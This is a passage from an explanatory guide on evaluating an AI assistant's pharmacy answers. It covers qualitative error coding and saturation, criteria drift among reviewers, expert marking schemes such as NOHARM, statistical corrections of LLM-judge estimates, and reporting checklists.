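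The scientists and the developer produced 49 codes, of which they shared 20, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For an answer describing how a team had tested an array of microphones, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also recorded a chronological error because the answer had left out the first test. The whole research team reduced the codes to seven broad categories in three two-hour meetings.

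The researchers then asked ten other scientists to write twelve questions each about their own papers and criticise the answers aloud. All seven categories appeared again, with some new codes inside them, such as invented equations. This suggests that the broad categories were fairly complete but the finer ones were not. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues write that the categories emerged afresh from the new comments but describe a method in which they applied their existing codes wherever these fitted. All ten scientists also came from the same NASA research centre, and every answer came from one older open model.

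The study's most useful finding for the pharmacy is that experts overlook some errors. The system often invented parts of citations, such as authors and page numbers. Only one of the ten scientists noticed this unprompted, by spotting a mistake in their own name. After the researchers gave them a list of questions to check, at least five others found invented citation details. The manager's running count of error types can therefore level off while the answers still contain types her pharmacists haven't noticed. After sorting the 22 rejections, she should have someone check some of the 78 accepted answers against a checklist.

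### Saturation and information power

A study reaches **saturation** when new cases reveal nothing new. Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for researchers building a theory from their data, and it later became the standard justification for small samples in health research. But Guest, Bunce and Johnson searched the literature for *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006) and found hardly any advice on how many interviews saturation takes, and no evidence for the general numbers that did exist.

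In "How Many Interviews Are Enough?" (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson tested how soon a study reaches saturation, the point at which new data hardly change the codebook (the list of codes with their definitions). They used 60 interviews from their own study of how women in Ghana and Nigeria talk about sex and how accurately people report it to researchers. After every six interviews, they recorded changes to the codebook. The 30 interviews from Ghana produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) came from the first six interviews and 100 (92%) from the first twelve. The 30 interviews from Nigeria added only five codes, and only one of those was new in substance.

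The popular rule that twelve interviews are enough comes from a study by Guest and colleagues, but its results are less reassuring for anyone looking for rare errors. Guest and colleagues divided their final 114 codes into three groups by how many of the women interviewed had expressed them. Twelve interviews revealed 35 of the 36 most common codes but only 82% of the 39 rarest, missing about seven.

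The paper's result depends on the participants having a lot in common and all being asked the same questions. If the questions kept changing, saturation would be "a moving target". The paper recommends larger samples for comparing groups, and warns against using its result to justify "quick and dirty" research. Saturation also depends on how finely the analyst divides the material. If the pharmacists had used a single type called "bad advice", they would have reached saturation at the first rejected answer.

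Later studies differ on how many interviews are enough. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency*, Francis and colleagues reached saturation at the 17th interview, and Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes that ran across several cultures. The methods guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* suggests about 12 to 20 for a fairly uniform group. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, state that researchers still don't agree on a minimum. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, argue that most of this work helps researchers plan a study but not judge whether they have collected enough data, and propose a method for judging this.

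Malterud and colleagues criticise the concept of saturation in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) because researchers apply the term inconsistently and it belongs to one method. They instead propose **information power**, the idea that the more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants the study needs. They name five factors that determine information power, and the manager could apply them as follows.

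- **Aim:** "Why do we reject answers about interactions?" needs fewer cases than "What is wrong with the assistant?"
- **Specificity of the sample:** Thirty queries that all involve two or more drugs say more about interactions than 30 mixed queries.
- **Established theory:** Pharmacists who start from a recognised classification of medication errors don't have to invent every type.
- **Quality of dialogue:** In an interview, this is how well the interviewer and participant communicate. For the pharmacy, it would be how much the pharmacists write. "Poor answer" is almost worthless as a reason.
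- **Analysis strategy:** Studying a few answers in depth takes fewer cases than looking for patterns across all of them.

Information power is a good guide to planning, but it doesn't provide a sample size or a stopping rule. The manager would still need a running count to know when to stop.

### Do rules for interviews work for model answers?

The reasoning behind saturation applies to model answers, but the sample size of twelve doesn't. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated studies in which saturation meant seeing every code at least once. The sample size needed depended more on the average chance of observing a code than on the number of codes. That chance can be high in an interview, because one person answers dozens of questions and can express many themes. Guest and colleagues found 80 codes in interviews with six women. The pharmacy found seven types of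 error in 100 answers, because most answers contained no error and the pharmacists recorded only one for each of the others. Twelve interviews will almost certainly include a theme that half the participants mention, but twelve answers will usually not include an error that occurs in 1% of answers.

The manager should therefore count rejected answers rather than queries when she judges saturation. She can also choose queries likely to cause trouble, such as those from patients with kidney disease. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, choosing each source so that it added at least one new code was much more efficient than sampling at random. Nobody can choose that well in practice, but a pharmacist's guess about where the assistant will fail should still work better than random sampling. However, counts from a hand-picked sample don't estimate how often problems occur in normal use.

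Patients' queries also fail to meet the condition that everyone should answer the same questions. The pharmacists may stop finding new types of error in answers about storage long before they do in answers about pregnancy, so the manager should keep a separate count for each topic. She also needs new counts when the assistant changes. If the developer releases a new version in March, the pharmacists can start with the list of error types from February, but they should read a new batch of answers to see which types remain and record any error that fits none of them.

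In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar adapt saturation for product teams. They recommend reviewing at least 100 records of user sessions and continuing as long as new records reveal new types of failure or change existing ones. A person should annotate at least the first 30 without help, because early suggestions from an AI agent could bias them. The agent then searches the remaining records for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects what it finds.

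This is practical advice from experienced teachers, not an experimental result. In the second stage, an agent that looks for failures like those already described will mostly find more of the same types, so the running count can level off because of how the agent searches. Before the manager concludes that there is nothing new, her pharmacists should draw one last batch at random and read it.

### Criteria that change during grading

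Reviewers can also change their minds about what counts as an error. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this **criteria drift**. Their tool, EvalGen, turns a person's grades and criteria into automatic checks. Nine people who built products with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes. The main task was to check 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 listed the well-known people or organisations mentioned in a tweet.

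The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more lists they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to giving an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

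Even an apparently objective criterion could mean different things to different people. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags, but one thought a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike at all, while another was happy with the entry as long as the symbol was removed.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and a new model or prompt could start the process again. Their study is also small and qualitative, with the same strengths and limits as the pharmacy's. It shows convincingly that criteria drift happens and what it looks like, but it can't show how common drift is among pharmacists who have applied the same professional standards for years, or whether it would fade after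 a few hours of grading.

Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that the size of the drift varies. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study with twelve practitioners in which people again discovered their criteria as they read a model's scores. One participant asked whether the list of criteria would ever be complete. This is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors. In the university chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues followed, teaching experts revised a draft list of criteria after seeing the chatbot's answers and an LLM judge's scores. However, they made only minor edits, partly because they couldn't immediately see how a change would affect the scores.

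A reviewer can also give a different verdict without changing her criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was only 0.59. One person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the change to clearly exceed random variation. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the researchers gave originality, feasibility and the other criteria about the same relative importance both times. They seem to have kept their criteria and applied them inconsistently. But they couldn't add to the fixed list of eight criteria, so the study could not have detected the first kind of drift that Shankar and colleagues saw.

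Scores alone can hide such changes in how evaluators judge. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged model answers over three rounds. They reduced a detailed list of criteria to a few general impressions, and gave different explanations even when their scores were identical. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. If the pharmacists wrote down their reasons, the manager could notice if they did the same.

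The people who sort the reasons can also change how they sort as they work. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compared an AI tool's coding of documents with human coding, and the mismatches increased modestly over the last fifth of the documents. The human coders may have been tired or changed their standards. The pharmacy's two readers should therefore read the reasons in different orders.

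Criteria drift is useful while the manager is learning what a good answer is, but it makes a measurement less reliable. If her pharmacists start requiring a phone number halfway through, they will have judged the first 50 answers and the last 50 by different criteria. She could use 30 answers to settle the criteria, write down the final version, and calculate the acceptance rate only from the other 70. That would widen the margin of error from about eight percentage points to about ten. Alternatively, the pharmacists could judge all 100 again by the final criteria, but this takes longer and they may be inclined to repeat their first verdicts.

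### Can a small study be fair?

Sceptics of qualitative studies often suspect that someone cherry-picked the examples. The manager can prevent this, as in a blind review, by fixing the list of queries in advance and accounting for every one, including the dull ones. The list doesn't have to be random if she only wants to find errors. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study deliberately wrote probing questions, but they wrote them before they saw any answers.

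Another complaint is that anyone can sort 22 reasons into neat types after reading them. A study can address this by fixing the types and then having other people apply them. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), a study of what learners thought of AI feedback on their writing, did this with 43 sets of comments. It used ten sets to define 14 codes, and two research assistants then separately applied the codes to all 43. The median kappa across the codes was 0.774, but the lowest was 0.449, so some codes deserve more trust than others. Because the test included the ten sets that had shaped the codes, the codes probably fit a little better than they would have fit entirely new comments.

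The pharmacy could do slightly better by asking two pharmacists who didn't devise the seven types to sort the next 20 rejected answers, with "none of these" as an option. Frequent use of that option would mean the list was incomplete, and frequent disagreement would mean the definitions were vague.

The objection that the types reflect one reader's taste is harder to answer. Husain and Shankar prefer a single reader, a domain expert they call a "benevolent dictator". This makes sense for a small team that wants to improve its product quickly, because one person can apply one standard without lengthy meetings. But a single reader also misses things. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, 29 of the 49 codes came from only the scientists or only the developer. If the manager wants to convince anyone outside her pharmacy, she needs at least a second reader, ideally one who trained elsewhere.

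Two readers can still share a taste. The best protection is to publish every query, answer, verdict and reason, so that a sceptical pharmacist elsewhere can sort them again. If the queries came from real patients, the manager would first need permission and would have to remove anything that could identify someone. Rewording a query can remove the detail that caused the error, so she should check that the pharmacist's reason still makes sense when read with the published version.

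### Matching the design to the decision

The manager needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. An undiscovered type of error mostly wastes time if a pharmacist checks every draft, but it could kill someone if the answers go straight to patients. In the table below, the sample sizes for finding errors and settling criteria are rules of thumb. Those for comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference, assuming one independent result per query.

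| Decision | Stakes | Expected difference | Smallest adequate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should we fix first? | Low: a pharmacist checks every draft | None to measure | Read at least 30 answers closely and up to 100 in total, continuing while new types appear; two people sort the reasons |
| What should the grading form include? | Low, but later results depend on it | None to measure | About 30 answers to settle the criteria, then 20 new ones to test them with two reviewers |
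| Is this assistant plainly unusable? | Low: the pharmacy keeps its present service | Very large: most drafts fail | 10 to 20 random queries, with two pharmacists giving reasons |
| Which of two assistants should draft replies? | Moderate: a poor choice wastes staff time | Large: one wins 70% of comparisons | About 50 queries, compared blind |
| Which of two similar assistants is better? | Moderate | Small: one wins 60% of comparisons | About 200 queries, compared blind; a qualitative study can't settle it |
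| What share of drafts is acceptable? | Moderate: the answer decides staffing | None, but the estimate should be within about eight points | 100 random queries |
| Is the assistant worse on one type of query? | Moderate to high | 80% acceptable on one type, 60% on another | About 80 random queries of each type |
| Can answers go to patients unchecked? | High: an error could cause serious injury | Harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers | About 3,000 random queries without one harmful answer; until then, a pharmacist checks every draft |

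## How can expert review and automated scoring be combined?

Teams can combine expert review and automated scoring in three main ways. Experts can write a marking scheme that a program applies to every new answer. They can check a random sample of an LLM judge's verdicts and use the errors they find to correct the judge's average score. Or they can use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to read.

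### Experts write the marking scheme once

In HealthBench and PRBench, experts write the criteria and a model applies them. Such a scheme can take a lot of work, as the medical test NOHARM shows. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. They altered details such as ages and laboratory values so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then checked the cases, and the final set had 100, ten from each of ten specialties.

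Eight language models suggested sensible and harmful things a doctor might do in each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, about 42 per case. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the options from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that doing it could cause severe harm, a 9 meant that not doing it could, and scores from 4 to 6 meant its value was uncertain. Three physicians rated each option without seeing one another's ratings, which gave 12,747 ratings. The researchers treated a potential harm as severe only if all three physicians did.

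The three ratings were within two points of one another for 95.5% of the options that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate. This figure may overstate how well physicians agree in general because it excludes options in the uncertain middle range. An option could fall in that range if one physician rated it 9 and another rated it 2.

An assistant reads a case and writes a plan in ordinary prose. One model splits the plan into separate actions and matches them to the options, and a second model corrects the matches. The grading program then calculates the score from physicians' ratings of the options. Recommending an option rated 2 counts as a moderate error of commission, and leaving out an option rated 9 counts as a severe error of omission. The models therefore have to identify actions but not judge whether they are good medicine. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, the program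 agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.80, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.78.

The final score combines the share of the assistant's matched recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate options it covered. A moderate harm counts eight times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not because of a medical opinion about how much worse a severe harm is.

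The researchers evaluated 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. The clinical tools did better than the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also applied the scheme to 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases in a randomised study. The physicians scored higher with AI help than without it, but still lower than many of the AI systems alone.

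Each case also had ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items. Results on the variants of a case were strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85), so by the design-effect formula the 1,100 items contain about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. Wu and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole cases to compute their intervals.

### What the marking scheme misses

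The pharmacy manager could use the same design. Her pharmacists would write criteria for 100 queries, and a program would score the answers of every new version of the assistant against those criteria at almost no cost. But the pharmacists would no longer read the answers, and fixed criteria can't cover everything they would have noticed.

The most serious gap is that NOHARM calculates the share of appropriate recommendations only from those that match a listed option. A new assistant therefore loses no points for suggesting a dangerous drug that none of the eight models had suggested, and gains none for suggesting a better treatment than any on the list. This problem could grow as assistants become less like the models that supplied the options.

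Automated scoring can also be too literal. Wu and colleagues found their program very strict, and it often scored an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Because physicians rated the options one at a time, nobody judged whether a whole plan made sense. A reply to a pharmacy patient could meet every criterion and still not say "go to hospital today" until the ninth paragraph. NOHARM doesn't check citations either.

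A marking scheme can also go out of date or leak. If a guideline changes, the old scheme will penalise an assistant that follows the new guideline. If the cases become public, developers can train on them. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases, kept the rest private, and built two systems that had memorised the public cases. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a large gap between a system's scores on the two sets is a warning sign of memorisation.

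The manager can limit these losses by having pharmacists read about 20 answers from each new version and focus mainly on advice the scheme doesn't cover.

### Experts correct the judge's average

A second design keeps experts involved with the new answers but asks them to read only a random sample. **Prediction-powered inference**, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, then combines their verdicts with the judge's:

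corrected estimate = judge's mean on the large set − judge's average error on the expert-labelled set

In the running example, the pharmacists accepted 78 of 100 answers. The manager now has an LLM judge score the same 100 answers, along with the assistant's answers to 1,000 further queries drawn at random from the same records. The judge passes 86% of the 1,000 and 87 of the 100 that the pharmacists read. Of those 100, it passes 11 that they rejected and fails 2 that they accepted, so its pass rate is too high by (11 − 2) / 100, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting 9 points from 86% gives a corrected estimate of 77%.

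The margin of error has two parts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as:

p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n further answers, d is the share of the m labelled answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, and b is the judge's average error. For the pharmacy, the formula gives 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000 plus (0.13 − 0.09²) / 100, or about 0.00134. Multiplying its square root, 0.037, by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 percentage points. The pharmacists' verdicts alone gave 78%, with a margin of about 8 points. The manager would need about 128 answers labelled by pharmacists to get the narrower margin without the judge, so the judge added the equivalent of about 28 expert labels.

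That is a modest gain from 1,000 automated verdicts. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second part of the formula, because 100 answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's average error. Scoring a million more answers automatically would raise the total from 128 labels to only about 141.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full, so the true differences between systems were known. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover those differences. The 95% intervals based only on one LLM judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone.

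### When the gain is larger and when it vanishes

The simple formula gives the judge's scores full weight, which can widen the margin of error. Suppose a judge disagreed with the pharmacists on 25 of the 100 answers, with its errors split almost evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures. Its average error would be close to zero, but the margin would be about 10 points, wider than without the judge. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight that is near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an excellent one.

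With tuning, the gain depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of expert labels that the combined result is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − r² × (1 − m / N))

Here m is the number of expert labels, N is the number of answers the judge scored, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels. For the pharmacy, r is about 0.58, so r² is 0.34. With m = 100 and N = 1,100, the result is as precise as one from about 145 expert labels alone, compared with 128 without tuning. The equivalent number of labels would be about 367 if r² were 0.8, and only 110 if r² were 0.1.

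The gain vanishes if the judge gives every answer the same verdict. A judge that passed everything would have a mean of 100% and an average error of 22 points, so the corrected estimate would be the pharmacists' own 78%. The gain is also small when the judge scores few answers beyond the labelled ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from the tuned method on a set of comparisons where models' preferences correlated weakly with people's.

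Bias in the judge matters much less than inconsistency, because the correction removes the bias. Gao and colleagues point out that even a judge whose scores tended to fall when the experts' scores rose would help, because its scores would still carry information about the experts' scores.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled queries from a public set of shopping searches. This cut the standard error of a measure of search quality by 21%, about as much as increasing the number of human-labelled queries from 30 to 48 would. The gain levelled off at about 100 automatically judged queries per human label. In a live search system, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 automated verdicts ranked three versions in the order that a later experiment on customers confirmed.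 The automated verdicts alone had overrated all three versions and did not distinguish between them.

Prediction-powered inference does little to improve estimates of rare harm. If the automated judge misses every dangerous answer and the 100 answers labelled by experts happen to contain none, the corrected estimate of the harm rate will be zero.

### Correcting the two kinds of error separately

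Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing. It requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. The pharmacy's judge passed 76 of the 78 acceptable answers (97%) but rejected only 11 of the 22 unacceptable ones (50%). The corrected rate is:

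(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.50 − 1) ≈ 76%

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few values of that rate. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they tested.

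The drawback is precision. Dividing by a number smaller than 1 magnifies every error, and the specificity here comes from only 22 answers.

| Method for the pharmacy | Estimate | Margin of error | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 78% | 8 points | 100 |
| Judge alone | 86% | 2 points, ignoring its bias | none |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | 7.2 points | 128 |
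| The same with tuning | 77% | 6.7 points | 145 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 76% | 13 points | about 40 |

The manager would therefore do better to discard the judge than to use the last method. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the corrected result to beat the same number of human labels alone, and at a true rate of 78% they must be about 89%. None of the seven judges they examined met this requirement on Chatbot Arena, although one did on an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the other correction in large samples.

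The one advantage of the older correction is that the manager can sometimes reuse old labels. Suppose patients ask harder questions next winter and only 60% of the answers are acceptable. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will pass about 78% of the answers. Subtracting last year's average error of 9 points would give about 69%, while the older correction would give the true 60%.

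That depends on the judge being equally good at spotting bad answers to hard and easy questions, and it may not be. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers reuse labels for one model's answers to correct another model's scores. On biology questions, the sensitivity and specificity of one judge, Mistral Large, added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for the other's. A total of 1 is no better than chance. After correction, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. If the manager compares two assistants, she should have pharmacists label a random sample of answers from each.

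### How many answers do the experts still have to read?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the precision a study needs. The researcher first works out how many expert labels would provide it without a judge, then estimates r² from a pilot. However many answers the judge scores, the experts must still read at least:

labels needed without a judge × (1 − r²)

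In one of Kim's examples, r² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 expert labels without a judge. If the judge scores 2,000 answers, 65 expert labels are enough, and 60 is the minimum however many answers it scores. The pharmacy's judge is weaker, with an r² of 0.34. For a margin of four points, pharmacists would have to label about 400 answers without the judge and more than 260 with it.

Kim also shows that experts should read more of the answers on which the judge is less reliable. If r² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half, the design that matches the precision of 200 labels with the fewest labels uses 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. But this usually requires only slightly fewer labels than an even split. The reduction is just over 2% if r² is 0.6 and 0.3, and it reaches 12.9% only in an extreme case.

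Kim calculated these results from a formula and didn't test them on real reviews. The main practical risk is that a pilot of a few dozen answers could make the judge look better than it is, and the manager would then plan for too few expert labels. Kim therefore suggests using a cautiously low r² in the calculation.

Arawjo provides free software, evalstats, for analysing studies with fewer than 100 items. It gives no results with fewer than 15 expert labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. In his simulations, an automated judge was worth using if the r² between its scores and the experts' was at least 0.4, at which point each expert label gave as much information as roughly one and a half labels without the judge. When r² was below 0.2, the judge added almost nothing. The pharmacy's r² of 0.34 is between these two thresholds.

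Arawjo ran about 3.7 million simulated studies in which there was no real difference. The nine corrected tests in evalstats produced false positives at about the intended rate, while ordinary tests on the judges' raw scores often produced far too many.

Arawjo also gives a realistic example with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges, whose agreement with human raters on a sample seemed respectable (weighted kappa = 0.66). Yet a standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo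 repeated the corrected test with 300 random choices of essays to label, and it gave a false result 5% of the time, as expected for a test with a 5% threshold.

For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would consider excellent. This happens because a judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a small bias towards one group can look like a real difference. A high kappa therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction.

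For every method in this design, the labelled answers must be a random sample, and nobody should use them to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the formula treats it as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per condition, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, and disclosing them.

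### The judge's verdicts choose what experts read

If the manager mainly wants to find errors, a random sample wastes much of her pharmacists' time, because they accept most answers. The judge rejected 13 of the 100 labelled answers, and the pharmacists also rejected 11 of those. If the same proportion holds for the 1,000 further answers, about 118 of the 140 that the judge rejected are unacceptable. Reviewing 50 of those 140 would then turn up about 42 unacceptable answers, compared with about 11 in a random sample of 50.

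Evaluators can also send an answer to experts when a judge has low confidence, when two judges disagree, or when a high-risk drug such as methotrexate is named. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes sending people the texts for which a model's stated confidence is lowest, and training a second model to predict the first model's errors.

The pharmacists can't treat such a sample as typical. They would reject 84% of the 50 answers from the judge's rejects, although the assistant's true rejection rate is about 22%. They would also see none of the roughly 109 answers that the judge wrongly passed in this example. Those make up nearly half of all the bad answers and could include the most dangerous.

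She can avoid both problems by having the pharmacists read 50 random answers from the 140 that the judge rejected and 50 from the 860 that it passed. Suppose they reject 42 of the first group and 6 of the second. The plain average is 48 out of 100, but the two groups need different weights:

- Each answer from the judge's rejects stands for 140 / 50, or 2.8 answers.
- Each answer from the judge's passes stands for 860 / 50, or 17.2 answers.

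The estimated number of bad answers is 42 × 2.8 + 6 × 17.2, or about 221 in 1,000, so the rejection rate is 22%, give or take about eight points. A random sample of 100 would give an equally precise estimate, but the pharmacists would have found about 22 bad answers to learn from instead of 48.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each answer's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that this method gives unbiased estimates even when some items are more likely to be chosen than others. But every answer must have some chance of selection, and the manager must know that chance. If she takes only the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, she can't use weighting to learn what the other 900 are like.

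Large weights also make the result sensitive to single verdicts. If the pharmacists rejected one more of the 50 answers that the judge passed, the estimated rate would rise by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.3 for one more of those it rejected. The most precise estimate would come from reviewing about 15 answers that the judge rejected and 85 that it passed, with a margin of just under seven points. The pharmacists would then find only about 23 bad answers, so the manager has to decide whether estimating the rate precisely matters more than finding bad answers.

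The weighting becomes more complicated if each verdict influences which answer the pharmacists read next. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes this step-by-step selection, which again biases the plain average, and an estimator that corrects the bias. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier verdicts don't affect which answers are chosen next, although newer ones relax this assumption. The pharmacy can avoid the difficulty by fixing the selection probabilities before anyone starts reading.

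## How should such an evaluation be reported?

The report should include the details readers need to interpret its main result. Suppose the pharmacy manager reports that pharmacists accepted 78% of the assistant's answers to 100 queries, but had drawn 110 and dropped ten because they were garbled. If the assistant would have failed all ten, its rate on everything patients sent would be 78 out of 110, or 71%. The 78% would also mean something different if the reviewers were students, if the supplier had paid them, or if the supplier had since replaced the model.

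### A checklist for the pharmacy

| Part of the study | What the manager should report |
|---|---|
| Queries | The source and dates of the records, how she chose the 100, and how many she dropped and why |
| Assistant | Model version, dates of the answers, full prompt, settings, search tools, and whether she kept the first answer each time |
| Reviewers | Number, qualifications and experience; how she recruited and paid them; any ties to her or the supplier |
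| Task | The exact question on the form, the definition of "acceptable", the reference works available, and the time per answer |
| Blinding | What she hid and how, and how often reviewers guessed the source correctly |
| Agreement | Raw agreement (80%) and kappa (0.38), both from the verdicts before discussion |
| Result | 78 of 100, with a 95% interval of 69% to 85%, and how she calculated it |
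| Data | Every query, answer, verdict and reason, or an explanation of what she left out |

The report should state how reviewers were paid, because pay can affect how they work. A pharmacist who earns a fixed sum per answer has a reason to hurry, and one who reviews answers during a normal shift may have patients waiting. The report should also describe precisely any ties between the reviewers and the supplier. The CLEVER paper was imprecise about this, calling its reviewers both employees and contractors.

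The manager should also report how often both pharmacists accepted an answer, both rejected it, only the first accepted it, and only the second accepted it. Readers can then calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer. Her interval should allow for repeated queries from one patient and for several verdicts on one answer.

Much of this takes little space to report. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), reviewers who were mostly university data librarians judged ten plans for handling research data, each in three versions, one by a person, one by a Llama model and one by a GPT model. The researchers had generated ten drafts with each model and report that they picked one at random. They asked the reviewers whether a person or an LLM had written each version, and they published the full survey and all the plans. They collected no names,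 email addresses or institutional identifiers.

Leaving out names protects reviewers less in a small pharmacy, where colleagues might recognise a pharmacist from the written reason for a single verdict. The manager should get her reviewers' consent before publishing individual verdicts. If she can't publish the patients' queries, she can still publish each verdict with the type of query and error, and let outside researchers read the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

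### HEDS, CHART, TRIPOD-LLM and QUEST

Several groups have published standards for reporting this kind of study. One is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a long form for language research. Belz and Thomson (2025) recommend in *HEDS 3.0* that researchers complete the form before the experiment and attach it to the paper. The new version replaces one broad question about the evaluators with four: whether they are experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any researcher took part as an evaluator.

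In medicine, the CHART guideline covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. Huo, Collins and colleagues settled on its 39 points after two rounds of voting by 531 people, including clinicians, journal editors and patients (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). TRIPOD-LLM covers almost any medical study of a language model. Of its 50 points, 32 apply to every study and the rest only to certain designs or tasks (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, 2025).

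| Must authors report... | HEDS 3.0 | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the answers? | No | Yes, with city and country | Yes, for closed models |
| Reasons for dropping data? | Only for evaluators and their ratings | No | Yes |
| Reviewers' background? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers' pay? | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers' ties to the researchers? | Yes | No, only authors' conflicts of interest | No, only authors' conflicts of interest |
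| Exact question put to reviewers? | Yes | No, only a description of the process | Instructions, but not word for word |
| Blinding? | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement between reviewers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Basis for the sample size? | Yes, a power analysis | Yes | No |
| All the model's answers? | A link, if shared | Yes | A statement on whether data are available |

CHART fits the pharmacy best because it was made for health advice and is the only one of the three with an item on blinding. But it doesn't require the manager to report how often her pharmacists agreed, so she should add the HEDS questions about evaluators and agreement. None of the three requires a test of the blinding, so she would have to add that herself.

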